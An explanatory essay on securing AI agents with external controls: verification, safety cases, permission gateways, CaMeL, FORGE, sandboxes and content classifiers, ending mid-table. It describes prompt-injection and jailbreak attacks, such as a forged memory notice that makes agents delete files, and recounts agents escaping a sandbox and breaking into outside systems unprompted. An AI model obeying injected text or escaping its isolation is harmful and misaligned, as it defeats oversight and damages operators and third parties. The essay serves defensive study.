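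Each problem in the contest consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A typical network reads handwritten digits. For one image $x$ with pixels $x_i$, the property might be

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the digit the network recognises, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any pixel. A proof rules out every attack within that limit on that image, but it doesn't cover larger changes or other images.

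One way to find a proof is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a small network computes $2a-b$ and outputs "safe" when the result is positive. If $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the network outputs "safe" for all of those inputs. In a network with many layers, the ranges can become too wide to show whether the result is always positive. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, uses a more precise version of this method and divides hard problems into smaller cases, which takes more computing time.

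These programs can handle several types of network, including transformers, which most language models use. But Ladner and colleagues still call verification "an open problem, despite significant efforts". Even a successful proof relies on an idealised description of the computer. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so the organisers had to write special rules for cases close to the boundary.

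Proving properties of language models is harder still, because the models are very large and many of the properties developers care about, such as not helping a criminal, have no exact definition that a proof could use. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change to each pixel, because a harmful request can keep its meaning even when every word changes.

Researchers publish guarantees for systems that contain large language models. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) explains that these guarantees cover the software around the model, a specified distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of actions, but not the worst-case behavior of the whole network. For instance, statistical methods can bound the chance of a catastrophic answer in conversations drawn from a chosen distribution, but that bound doesn't cover an attacker who chooses prompts some other way.

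Such guarantees are useful, and they are the best objection to a careless version of the third premise, such as "nothing about a language model can be proved". But the premise concerns failures over all inputs, which these guarantees still don't cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores simpler mathematical models as a route to verification, which could narrow this gap, but a company that deploys a model today has no such proof to rely on.

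### Better training and acceptable risk

Someone who accepts all this could still object that training keeps improving. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement. If progress continues, attacks may eventually take more effort than they are worth.

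A much lower failure rate would be enough for many products, since making attacks too difficult to be worthwhile is a good defence. But use is growing as well. If the failure rate falls to a fortieth while people use the model 40 times as much, the expected number of failures stays the same. Demonstrating a rate 40 times lower also takes 40 times as many tests without a failure. And a new model isn't always safer than the last, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

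The most practical objection is that no serious industry requires zero risk. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to write them too. By that standard, a model's risk has to be low enough for its particular job, and it is unreasonable to demand a guarantee over all inputs.

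This objection is right that not every use of a model requires a guarantee, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence that the risk is low enough. For a harm that must stay below one in a million, the three million clean tests are still necessary unless the safety case has some other support. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers usually assess a system in a defined environment and under intended use. Those conditions don't hold for an agent that reads email from strangers, because its environment isn't fixed and not all of its users mean well.

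OpenAI acknowledged some of these difficulties on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

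OpenAI's guidelines for training runs don't rely on training alone. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 explains that the documents must cover alignment training, sandboxes and real-time monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. For models in use, OpenAI also combines alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026.

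Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under commercial pressure might then approve dangerous models on the basis of weak arguments. The same could happen with a safety case built on sandboxes and monitoring, so adding controls outside the model doesn't automatically answer Westover's objection.

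For a narrow action, an outside check can make the evidence much easier to collect. Suppose a bank wants fewer than one forbidden payment in ten million tasks. By the rule of three, showing this by testing the model alone would take about 30 million tests without a failure. If the model attempts a forbidden payment in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and a separate check misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those attempts, the combined rate meets the target. Showing those two rates would take about 30,000 tests of the model and 3,000 of the check, all without a failure.

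That saving depends on the check catching the payments the model actually attempts at least as well as it caught those in its test. An attacker who searched for a weakness in both the model and the check could make the check less reliable than that, and random tests would not reveal it. But if the check is a payment limit in a few lines of code, an engineer can read the code and work out which payments it will block, whatever the model was persuaded to request.

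## Checking actions outside the model: permissions and validators

A payment limit works only if the software checks every payment against it. If the bank's agent can send money another way or edit the file that stores the limit, the check can't guarantee that payments stay within the limit. More than fifty years ago, security engineers worked out the requirements for such a check, when people with different security clearances began to share computers and any of them might write a hostile program.

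James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on that problem for the US Air Force. The study's answer is now known as a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy before it happens. It has to meet three demands:

- Every action must go through it, with no route around it.
- The programs it controls must be unable to change it or its rules.
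- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's panel wanted a design that people could analyse, because testing had proved a weak way to establish security. The "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers of the time had always succeeded. The panel wrote that if a team had failed, the only conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown, and the same is true of a language model when a test finds no failures.

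In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for such checks. One is denial by default, where the check lists what it permits and refuses everything else. Another is least privilege, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise as operating with "the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". They also wanted the design kept simple, because ordinary users don't try forbidden actions and so never find the flaws that would let those actions through.

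### A refund, from request to payment

Take a shop whose customer-service agent may refund up to £100 to the buyer of an order. A customer writes that the £90 kettle in order 4471 arrived broken. The model produces a tool call with the name of the refund function, the order number and the amount. A gateway, which is a program between the model and the payment system, then does the following:

1. Identity check: the gateway takes the customer's account number from the website's sign-in session, looks up who bought order 4471, and stops if the two don't match. It ignores anything the conversation contains about who the customer is.
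2. Argument validation: a validator, which is ordinary code that tests the form or values of an output, confirms that the order exists and that the amount is a positive sum in pounds and pence. It rejects calls with missing or extra fields.
3. Policy decision: the gateway compares the amount with the shop's limits.
4. Execution: the gateway refunds the card that paid for the order, using a payment credential that the model never receives.
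5. Log: the gateway records the call, the decision and the rule behind it. It also returns the result to the model, so that the model can correct a rejected call or explain the refusal to the customer.

The tool call has no field for the recipient, so nothing the model writes can send the money to a different card.

The policy needs more care than "no refund over £100" suggests. Let $r$ be the requested refund, $R$ the amount already refunded on the order and $P$ the price paid. The gateway permits the refund only if

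$$r > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r + R \le \min(100, P).$$

The kettle refund passes, because $90 + 0$ is no more than 90. A second request for £90 fails. Without $R$ in the formula, the customer could collect £90 ten times, and every call would be within the limit. The gateway also has to process refunds for the same order one at a time, since two simultaneous calls could both be checked while $R$ is still zero.

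Denial by default matters even in a rule this short. Many programming languages have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether it is larger or smaller than something always returns "false". Code that refuses a refund if the amount is more than 100 would therefore let NaN through, while code that permits a refund only if the amount is at most 100 would stop it.

| What could go wrong | With the gateway in place |
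|---|---|
| A customer talks the model into a £5,000 refund | Impossible |
| The model refunds a stranger's order | Impossible |
| The money goes to an attacker's card | Impossible |
| The shop refunds the same kettle ten times | Impossible |
| The kettle was never broken | The shop can lose £90 |
| Only the £9 lid was missing, but the model refunds £90 | The shop can lose £81 |
| The model refuses a refund that the shop owes | Still possible |
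| The model promises £5,000 in the chat | Still possible, though no money moves |

"Impossible" depends on some assumptions, none of which concern the model's behaviour: the code has no bug, the order records are correct, the payment system accepts refunds only from the gateway, and nobody has stolen the customer's account.

The wrong refund of £90 gets through because its tool call is identical to that of a correct one. To stop it, the gateway would have to check whether the kettle was broken. The shop could ask for a photograph, but a person or a model would have to judge it. Small losses can also add up. With 10,000 orders of £100 or more, a model that refunded everyone could cost the shop £1 million without breaking the rule. A daily limit of £2,000 on total refunds would cap that loss, although some honest customers might have to wait.

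### Why permission can't come from text

Suppose the customer writes that a supervisor has approved a £400 refund. The claim may be true, but a liar could write the same words, and the model has no basis for treating identical text differently. Training could teach it to distrust every such claim, which would be safer, but it would then also refuse refunds that a supervisor had approved.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, makes the same argument about agents that store notes in a memory. The model receives a claim of authority in untrusted text as tokens like any others, so an attacker can forge one. Leong planted a forged notice in an agent's memory, ordering the agent to delete files. With one fixed wording of the notice, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the delete function in all 150 of their trials. Without the notice, they did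 so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, which made the attack easier.

Results varied greatly with the set-up. Across 50 prompts and 29 model services, the average deletion rate was between 1.2% and 20.2%, depending on which deletions counted. These figures show that a model's judgement of such claims is a poor basis for a permission system, though they can't predict how often a particular product would fail.

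The shop can instead have a supervisor sign in to the staff system and approve the refund there. The system then creates a permission token, a short record such as "order 4471, up to £400, valid until 5 pm, number 17", and signs it with a secret key. If anyone changes £400 to £4,000, the signature no longer matches. The gateway crosses off number 17 after use, so nobody can use the token twice. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of permission a capability, which they defined as an "unforgeable ticket".

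The model never receives the token or the key. It submits the refund request in the usual way, and the gateway checks whether it holds a valid token for that order. The token is kept out of the conversation because a model can reveal what it has read, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the secret code in its system prompt.

Leong tested signed tokens in 1,350 trials with file-deleting agents. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before any model read them. In the other trials, agents tried 83 times to delete something outside their token's scope, and none of those files were deleted. In 34 of those attempts, the path looked permitted but led outside the scope, so a check that only compared the text of file paths would have missed them. Leong describes this as a test that the code works, not a measure of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

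The tokens did not prevent misuse within their scope. In 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid token was persuaded to delete files that the token covered. The wrong £90 refund was the same kind of failure.

An operating system can enforce permissions too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran the agents of AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, in isolated compartments on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Each compartment had permission to call only the functions its task needed. The model still saw the full list of functions, so any difference in results came from the enforcement. Under attack, the model tried 2,095 calls to functions outside its permissions, and the kernel blocked them all.

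### CaMeL: planning before reading

A list of permitted functions is not enough when the danger depends on where information came from. An agent may need to send emails, but it should not send them to an address that a stranger hid in a web page. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by having the agent settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted.

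*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call.

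Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks the shop's agent to check the courier's report and refund the order if the report mentions damage. The planning model might write:

```
report  = get_courier_report(order=4471)
damaged = quarantined_model("Does this report mention damage?", report)
if damaged:
    refund(order=4471, amount=90)
```

If someone has hidden an instruction in the report to refund order 9902 as well, that order isn't refunded, because the planning model never reads the report and the program has no line for that order. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model answer "yes" when there was no damage. Untrusted text can influence which of the planned steps run, but it can't add a new one. Policies on the values provide a further check, such as blocking an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to see it.

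Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts the user's own request. In the shop, the user is the customer, who may be lying, and the planning model will write a program for whatever the customer asks, so the shop still needs its refund limit. Tallam and Miller also warn of indirect leaks. If a secret value determines how many requests a program makes, an outsider who can count the requests can work out the value.

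#### What the protection costs

Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL originally solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller give 67%, perhaps from an earlier version of the work. A drop of seven points would be modest, but the drops were larger in later tests with other tasks and models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together, with 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL cut the average share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

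On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The task is difficult partly because the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing it. The researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. Stronger models seem to handle this restriction better, so the loss may keep shrinking.

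All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the way agents delegate work. An agent may copy untrusted text into the instructions it gives another agent, whose planning model then treats that text as a request from its user. In one demonstration, the agents emailed job applicants' details to an outsider even though every agent used CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data between agents separately from instructions. No attack succeeded after that change, but the task success rate on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

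### Rules about what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, FORGE, that lets the agent change its plan as it works. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in an event graph, with arrows from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards and applies the policy to everything it finds.

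The policies are written in Datalog, a language for logical rules. One rule against data theft is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One rule blocks an action that sends something outside the organisation if untrusted text may have influenced the action and it may contain secret data. Other rules pass the labels "tainted" and "has secret" along the arrows between steps, so the labels still apply many steps later. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the monitor blocks it.

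The shop could use a similar rule for large refunds:

```
Deny(a) :- RefundOver100(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Here "HasApproval" would be true only if the graph contained an approval from the staff system. A customer's claim to have approval would be recorded as an ordinary message and wouldn't count. FORGE can also add a credential to an approved web request, so the agent never has to hold it.

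Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the graph includes every relevant influence. If an arrow is missing from the graph, a dangerous action could get through. FORGE treats a model's message as influenced by every part of the conversation, because nobody can tell which parts shaped it. This is the safe choice, but it makes unnecessary arrows more likely, and those could block harmless actions.

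The effect on usefulness was very different in customer service and on AgentDojo:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline tasks completed in all four trials | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Shop tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Shop tasks completed in all four trials | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when not under attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

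The airline and shop tasks come from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, and the figures are averages for three models. Enforcement helped there because FORGE gave the agent the reason for each refusal, so the agent could correct its mistake. GPT-5.2 gained the most on the airline tasks, where its score rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

When Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, security improved but usefulness fell by 21 points. This is probably because the airline's rules state exactly what an agent may do in a booking, whereas the AgentDojo policy relies on general principles to determine whether the user wanted an action. Under a stricter policy, which blocked every consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. Speed was not a problem, since the median check on the airline tasks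 took less than a millisecond.

### What a strict monitor still lets through

Aljumaily and colleagues tested how well a monitor can prevent harm when the model it checks often obeys attackers. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks with 156 attacks for each defence. Their strictest monitor permitted only the actions each task needed and restricted where confidential data could go.

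With this monitor in place, the smaller model attempted what the attacker wanted in 64% of attacks and the larger one in 84%, but only 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 12 of 156 against the larger. All 14 were on a single task, where the agent had to report pressure readings and the attacker got it to write a false report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the monitor had no way to check whether the contents were true. Each task had 12 attacks, so the larger model wrote a false report every time. The monitor limited which attacks could work, but how often they worked still depended on the model.

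The result is partly built into the test, because the monitor's permissions matched the list that the researchers used to judge whether an action was authorised. A real company wouldn't have such a perfect list. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and a defence based on the model itself could do better than the monitor against them. Marking untrusted text and asking the model to detect attacks stopped all 156 attacks on the larger model, but let 10% through on the smaller one. A company would have to measure that defence again for each new model and kind of attack.

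The strict monitor also prevented mistakes unrelated to attacks. With it in place, the share of ordinary runs in which the smaller model took unauthorised actions fell from 40% to 0%, and the share it completed rose from 50% to 71%.

### Mistakes in the rules

A monitor will enforce a rule even if the rule is bad, and mistakes in the code can undermine a good one. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four monitors on 33 versions of attacks that requested forbidden actions in different forms. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks of the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. The strictest monitor, which used permissions for each task, let one through.

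The simple and careful checks did about equally well in the tests with real models, letting through 21% and 22% of attacks on the larger model. Those attacks didn't try different forms of the same request, so they didn't expose the simple check's weakness. A shop that tested its gateway only with ordinary conversations could miss the same kind of flaw.

Permission rules can't always express the restriction their author wants. Cedar, a policy language used in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service, can restrict an agent to a fixed list of resources, but *LACUNA* (2026) notes that such policies can't control how information flows within a permitted operation. If the shop's agent may look up orders and email customers, a Cedar rule might not stop it from putting one customer's address in an email to another customer.

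A policy can also be wrong about what a tool does. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) give this as a reason to vet tools before an agent can use them. They tested 16 tools, half of which hid malicious behaviour behind an ordinary description. Rules based on the tools' descriptions and their behaviour when run classified 88% of the tools correctly. The published scores are consistent with the rules missing two malicious tools and rejecting no harmless ones. Adding evidence from the source code revealed more risks but also caused the rules to reject more harmless tools. These rates are very rough because the test included only 16 tools.

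### When safe rules block ordinary work

A monitor's security figures, like refusal rates, mean little without a measure of usefulness. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares its monitor with several others on the AgentDojo benchmark and on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks.

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
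|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65–88% | 3.1–6.9% | 47–77% | 3.6–11.1% |
| ActGov | 61–76% | 0% | 43–67% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Adapted CaMeL | 18–31% | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0% |

(Each range covers four models. Tasks completed are those without an attack.)

ActGov stopped almost all attacks, with moderate drawbacks. But the attacks were not very demanding, and *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges that its own are relatively weak against the newest models. CaMeL probably scored zero on AgentDyn for two reasons. Many of those tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on something it has just read, which works badly with a fixed plan. Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, and its low AgentDojo score suggests that the adapted version is much less useful than the original.

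An agent may complete few tasks under rules written for a different kind of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 60% of AgentDyn tasks with policies developed for AgentDyn, but only 10% with policies developed for AgentDojo, although no attacks succeeded with the AgentDojo policies. A company that gives its agent new duties will probably need to rewrite the policy.

Even a simple rule can block an action the user wants. The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) permits high-risk actions, such as cancelling or deleting, only if the user's request contains a matching word. Software can check this rule instantly, but if a customer tries to cancel an order by writing "I've changed my mind about the kettle", the gateway may find no matching word and block the cancellation.

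### Who writes the rules

The refund policy fits on one line, but many organisations have hundreds of rules written in ordinary language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Other researchers had turned 23 of those rules into code by hand.

Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro draft the policy in Cedar. A program then checked the draft for errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply, and another model compared the draft's meaning with the original text. The resulting policy covered more of the 88 rules than the handwritten code did.

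It was also very strict. When Mondl and colleagues applied it to recordings of earlier agents, it blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record, even when the task was ordinary. Two of the rules responsible for the most blocks required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. An agent told why its call had failed might have done both and continued, as the airline agents did, but the recorded agents couldn't respond to a refusal. The study didn't measure how much useful work agents could still do under these rules.

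#### What a solver can prove

Software can check a drafted policy more thoroughly than any set of examples. ActGov uses Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. For the shop, the question would be whether any values exist such that

$$\text{the policy permits } r \quad\text{and}\quad r + R > 100.$$

If the policy limits only individual refunds, Z3 could return $r = 60$ and $R = 60$, showing that two permitted refunds can total £120. The shop would then correct the rule and run the solver again. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the limit holds for every possible combination. Nobody can yet give this kind of guarantee for a large language model.

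The proof covers only the rules and the facts they use. If a rule has £100 where the owner meant £10, Z3 can't detect the error. At runtime, ActGov also relies on a language model to extract some of the facts, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email. If the model extracts a fact incorrectly, a proven policy can still produce the wrong decision. FORGE can use a model to translate written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to check that each rule matches the original and that none is missing.

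In ActGov's tests, human-reviewed policies still allowed more legitimate work than fully automated ones, with about the same security. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and human reviewers to write their main policies, and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 60% of AgentDyn tasks under them. Under policies that three other models wrote without human review, it completed between 28% and 53%. No more than 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any of these policies. The human-reviewed policies also had more training examples and more rounds of revision, so review alone may not explain the difference.

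### Approval by habit

Some decisions don't fit any rule, so many systems ask a person to approve them. The system must then decide when to ask. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested leaving this to the model. Three models were told to require approval for dangerous actions, and each judged 150 cases five times. Of 2,249 completed responses, 85 contained no decision that software could read. In the shop, the gateway can instead ask a supervisor whenever a refund is over £100.

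Asking a person for approval too often can make the approval meaningless. Suppose a supervisor sees 200 refund requests a day and one is fraudulent. A supervisor who approves them all unread is right 99.5% of the time, and so gets almost no sign that the habit is a problem. If software passes on only the ten most suspicious requests and the fraudulent one is among them, approving everything is wrong 10% of the time, and the supervisor can give each request 20 times as much attention.

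Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests when fresh and fewer as requests pile up. With the strictest monitor, asking the reviewer about the most severe actions made no difference because the monitor already blocked every forbidden action. Asking instead about permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7% when the model was fully compromised. This required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task, and more harm got through when the reviewer tired more easily.

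Tallam and Miller suggest matching the amount of approval to the risk. An agent could read public information freely, ask for a quick confirmation before some easily undone changes, and need full approval for anything irreversible. For a large refund, the approval screen should show the order, the amount and the recipient from the gateway's own records. A customer who has misled the model may also have influenced its summary of the case, so a supervisor who reads only that summary could be misled too.

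## Limiting damage and watching behaviour: sandboxes, classifiers and monitoring

A gateway can check refunds because every refund arrives as the same kind of tool call. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to check this way, because one program can read files, contact other computers and delete data, and nobody can list in advance what it will do. A chatbot with no tools makes no calls to check, and any harm is in the text of its answers. For these cases, developers use sandboxes, classifiers and monitoring.

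| Control | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach | Isolation without flaws |
| Content classifier | Makes harmful text less likely to get through | New attacks resembling those in its training and tests |
| Monitoring | Lets people or software step in sooner | Someone noticing the behaviour and acting before the damage is done |

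Of the three, only a sandbox can support a guarantee, because it blocks access whether or not anyone recognises the agent's behaviour as harmful. Classifiers and monitors depend on detecting harmful behaviour, and they can misclassify it.

### What a sandbox shuts off

Suppose the shop with the refund agent has another agent that repairs its website. This agent works on a separate virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, with three limits:

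- Files: the machine holds only a copy of the website's code. The customer database is somewhere else, so no program that the agent writes can open it.
- Network: the machine blocks every connection except one to a test version of the payment system.
- Credentials: the machine holds no passwords or keys for the shop's real systems. When the agent finishes, software outside the sandbox collects the changed files, and a developer reviews them before they go live.

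The shop needs to limit the agent's access to both files and the network. If it restricted only the network, the agent could change a program elsewhere on the computer, and that program might later run outside the sandbox with an employee's permissions. If it restricted only files, the agent could send a stranger everything it was allowed to read, or attack other computers. If a readable file contained a password, the agent could also use it to log in to other systems.

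With all the limits in place, the shop can claim that nothing the agent does will reach the customer database. This assumes that the isolation software has no exploitable flaw, the limits are set correctly, and the test payment system is secure. An agent that took control of the payment system could use any access that system has. The sandbox also doesn't check the quality of the agent's work, so the agent could add a security hole to the website and the developer who reviews the code could miss it.

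### When isolation failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full abilities, it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. Around 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

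Detection was slow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal team had seen some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it.

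OpenAI took the research model that was mainly responsible out of use and encrypted it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out broader changes:

- Any work that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox.
- The company redesigned its network barriers so that a break-in at one point does not by itself open the way to the internet.
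- It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account keeps even when it isn't using them.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

These changes delayed training and required a lot of computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

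The company also said it believed, based on later testing, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A heading in OpenAI's technical report makes the weaker claim that they would have detected it as unsafe. Detection prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it in time. Testing against a known incident also does not show how the safeguards would handle a new one.

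Anthropic and Meta also reported similar incidents in tests involving the security firm Irregular, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

#### Why a sandbox is harder to trust than a payment limit

A sandbox relies on an operating system, virtual machine software and network equipment, which together contain far too much code for one person to check, unlike the short code that enforces a payment limit. It therefore falls short of the 1972 standard for a reference monitor. Its guarantee is also weaker against a model that is better at finding software flaws, because that model is more likely to find one in the sandbox. Hacking skill doesn't help a model that can only submit refund requests to sound code.

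OpenAI now uses its strongest models to test its barriers. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that these models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The discoveries let the company repair those flaws, but they also suggest that others remain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

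Removing access is one way to strengthen the guarantee. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which leaves fewer connections to secure. This suits training better than many products, since an agent that books flights needs to connect to the airline.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A sandbox can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, because the product exists to deliver text to the user. Developers can instead put a content classifier, a second trained model, between the chatbot and the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the version that Anthropic developed. The "constitution" here is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and is separate from the document about how Claude should behave. The method works as follows:

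1. Developers write rules for both sides of the line. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software produces more varied examples by translating and rewording them and by applying known jailbreak styles.
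4. Developers fine-tune two language models on the labelled examples. One checks the user's request. The other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears, and after every token it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, software cuts the answer off.

One weakness of refusal training is that it can mostly affect the first few words of an answer. Because the output classifier checks every token, it can stop an answer that starts innocently and becomes harmful 200 words later. Developers can also cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and retraining the classifiers, without modifying the chatbot.

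#### Two tests of two different systems

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of a set of dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions.

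However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a product. The thousands of hours of testing therefore show that a very strict classifier can resist determined attackers, but not that a usable one can.

One report did seem to show a complete break of the prototype. The cause was a programming error in the code around the classifier, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

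Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system to block information about chemical weapons. On a fixed set of automatically generated jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. This test did not include people who could revise their attacks. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

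### The successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack four systems that all refused very little ordinary traffic. The earlier design was weaker than the prototype's results had suggested. Testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions, with the answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Each jailbreak took an average of 27 hours' work.

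Part of the problem was that the output classifier saw the answer without the request, and an answer can look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Testers still found one jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but finding it took 100 hours.

The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, so the next step was to use it less. In a two-stage design, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

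In the final version, the first stage adds very little computation. It uses a probe, the same kind of weighted sum that Cao and colleagues used to look for signs of harm in a model's activations. The chatbot already computes those activations to produce its reply. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one of Google's open models needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a larger classifier's.

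| System | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
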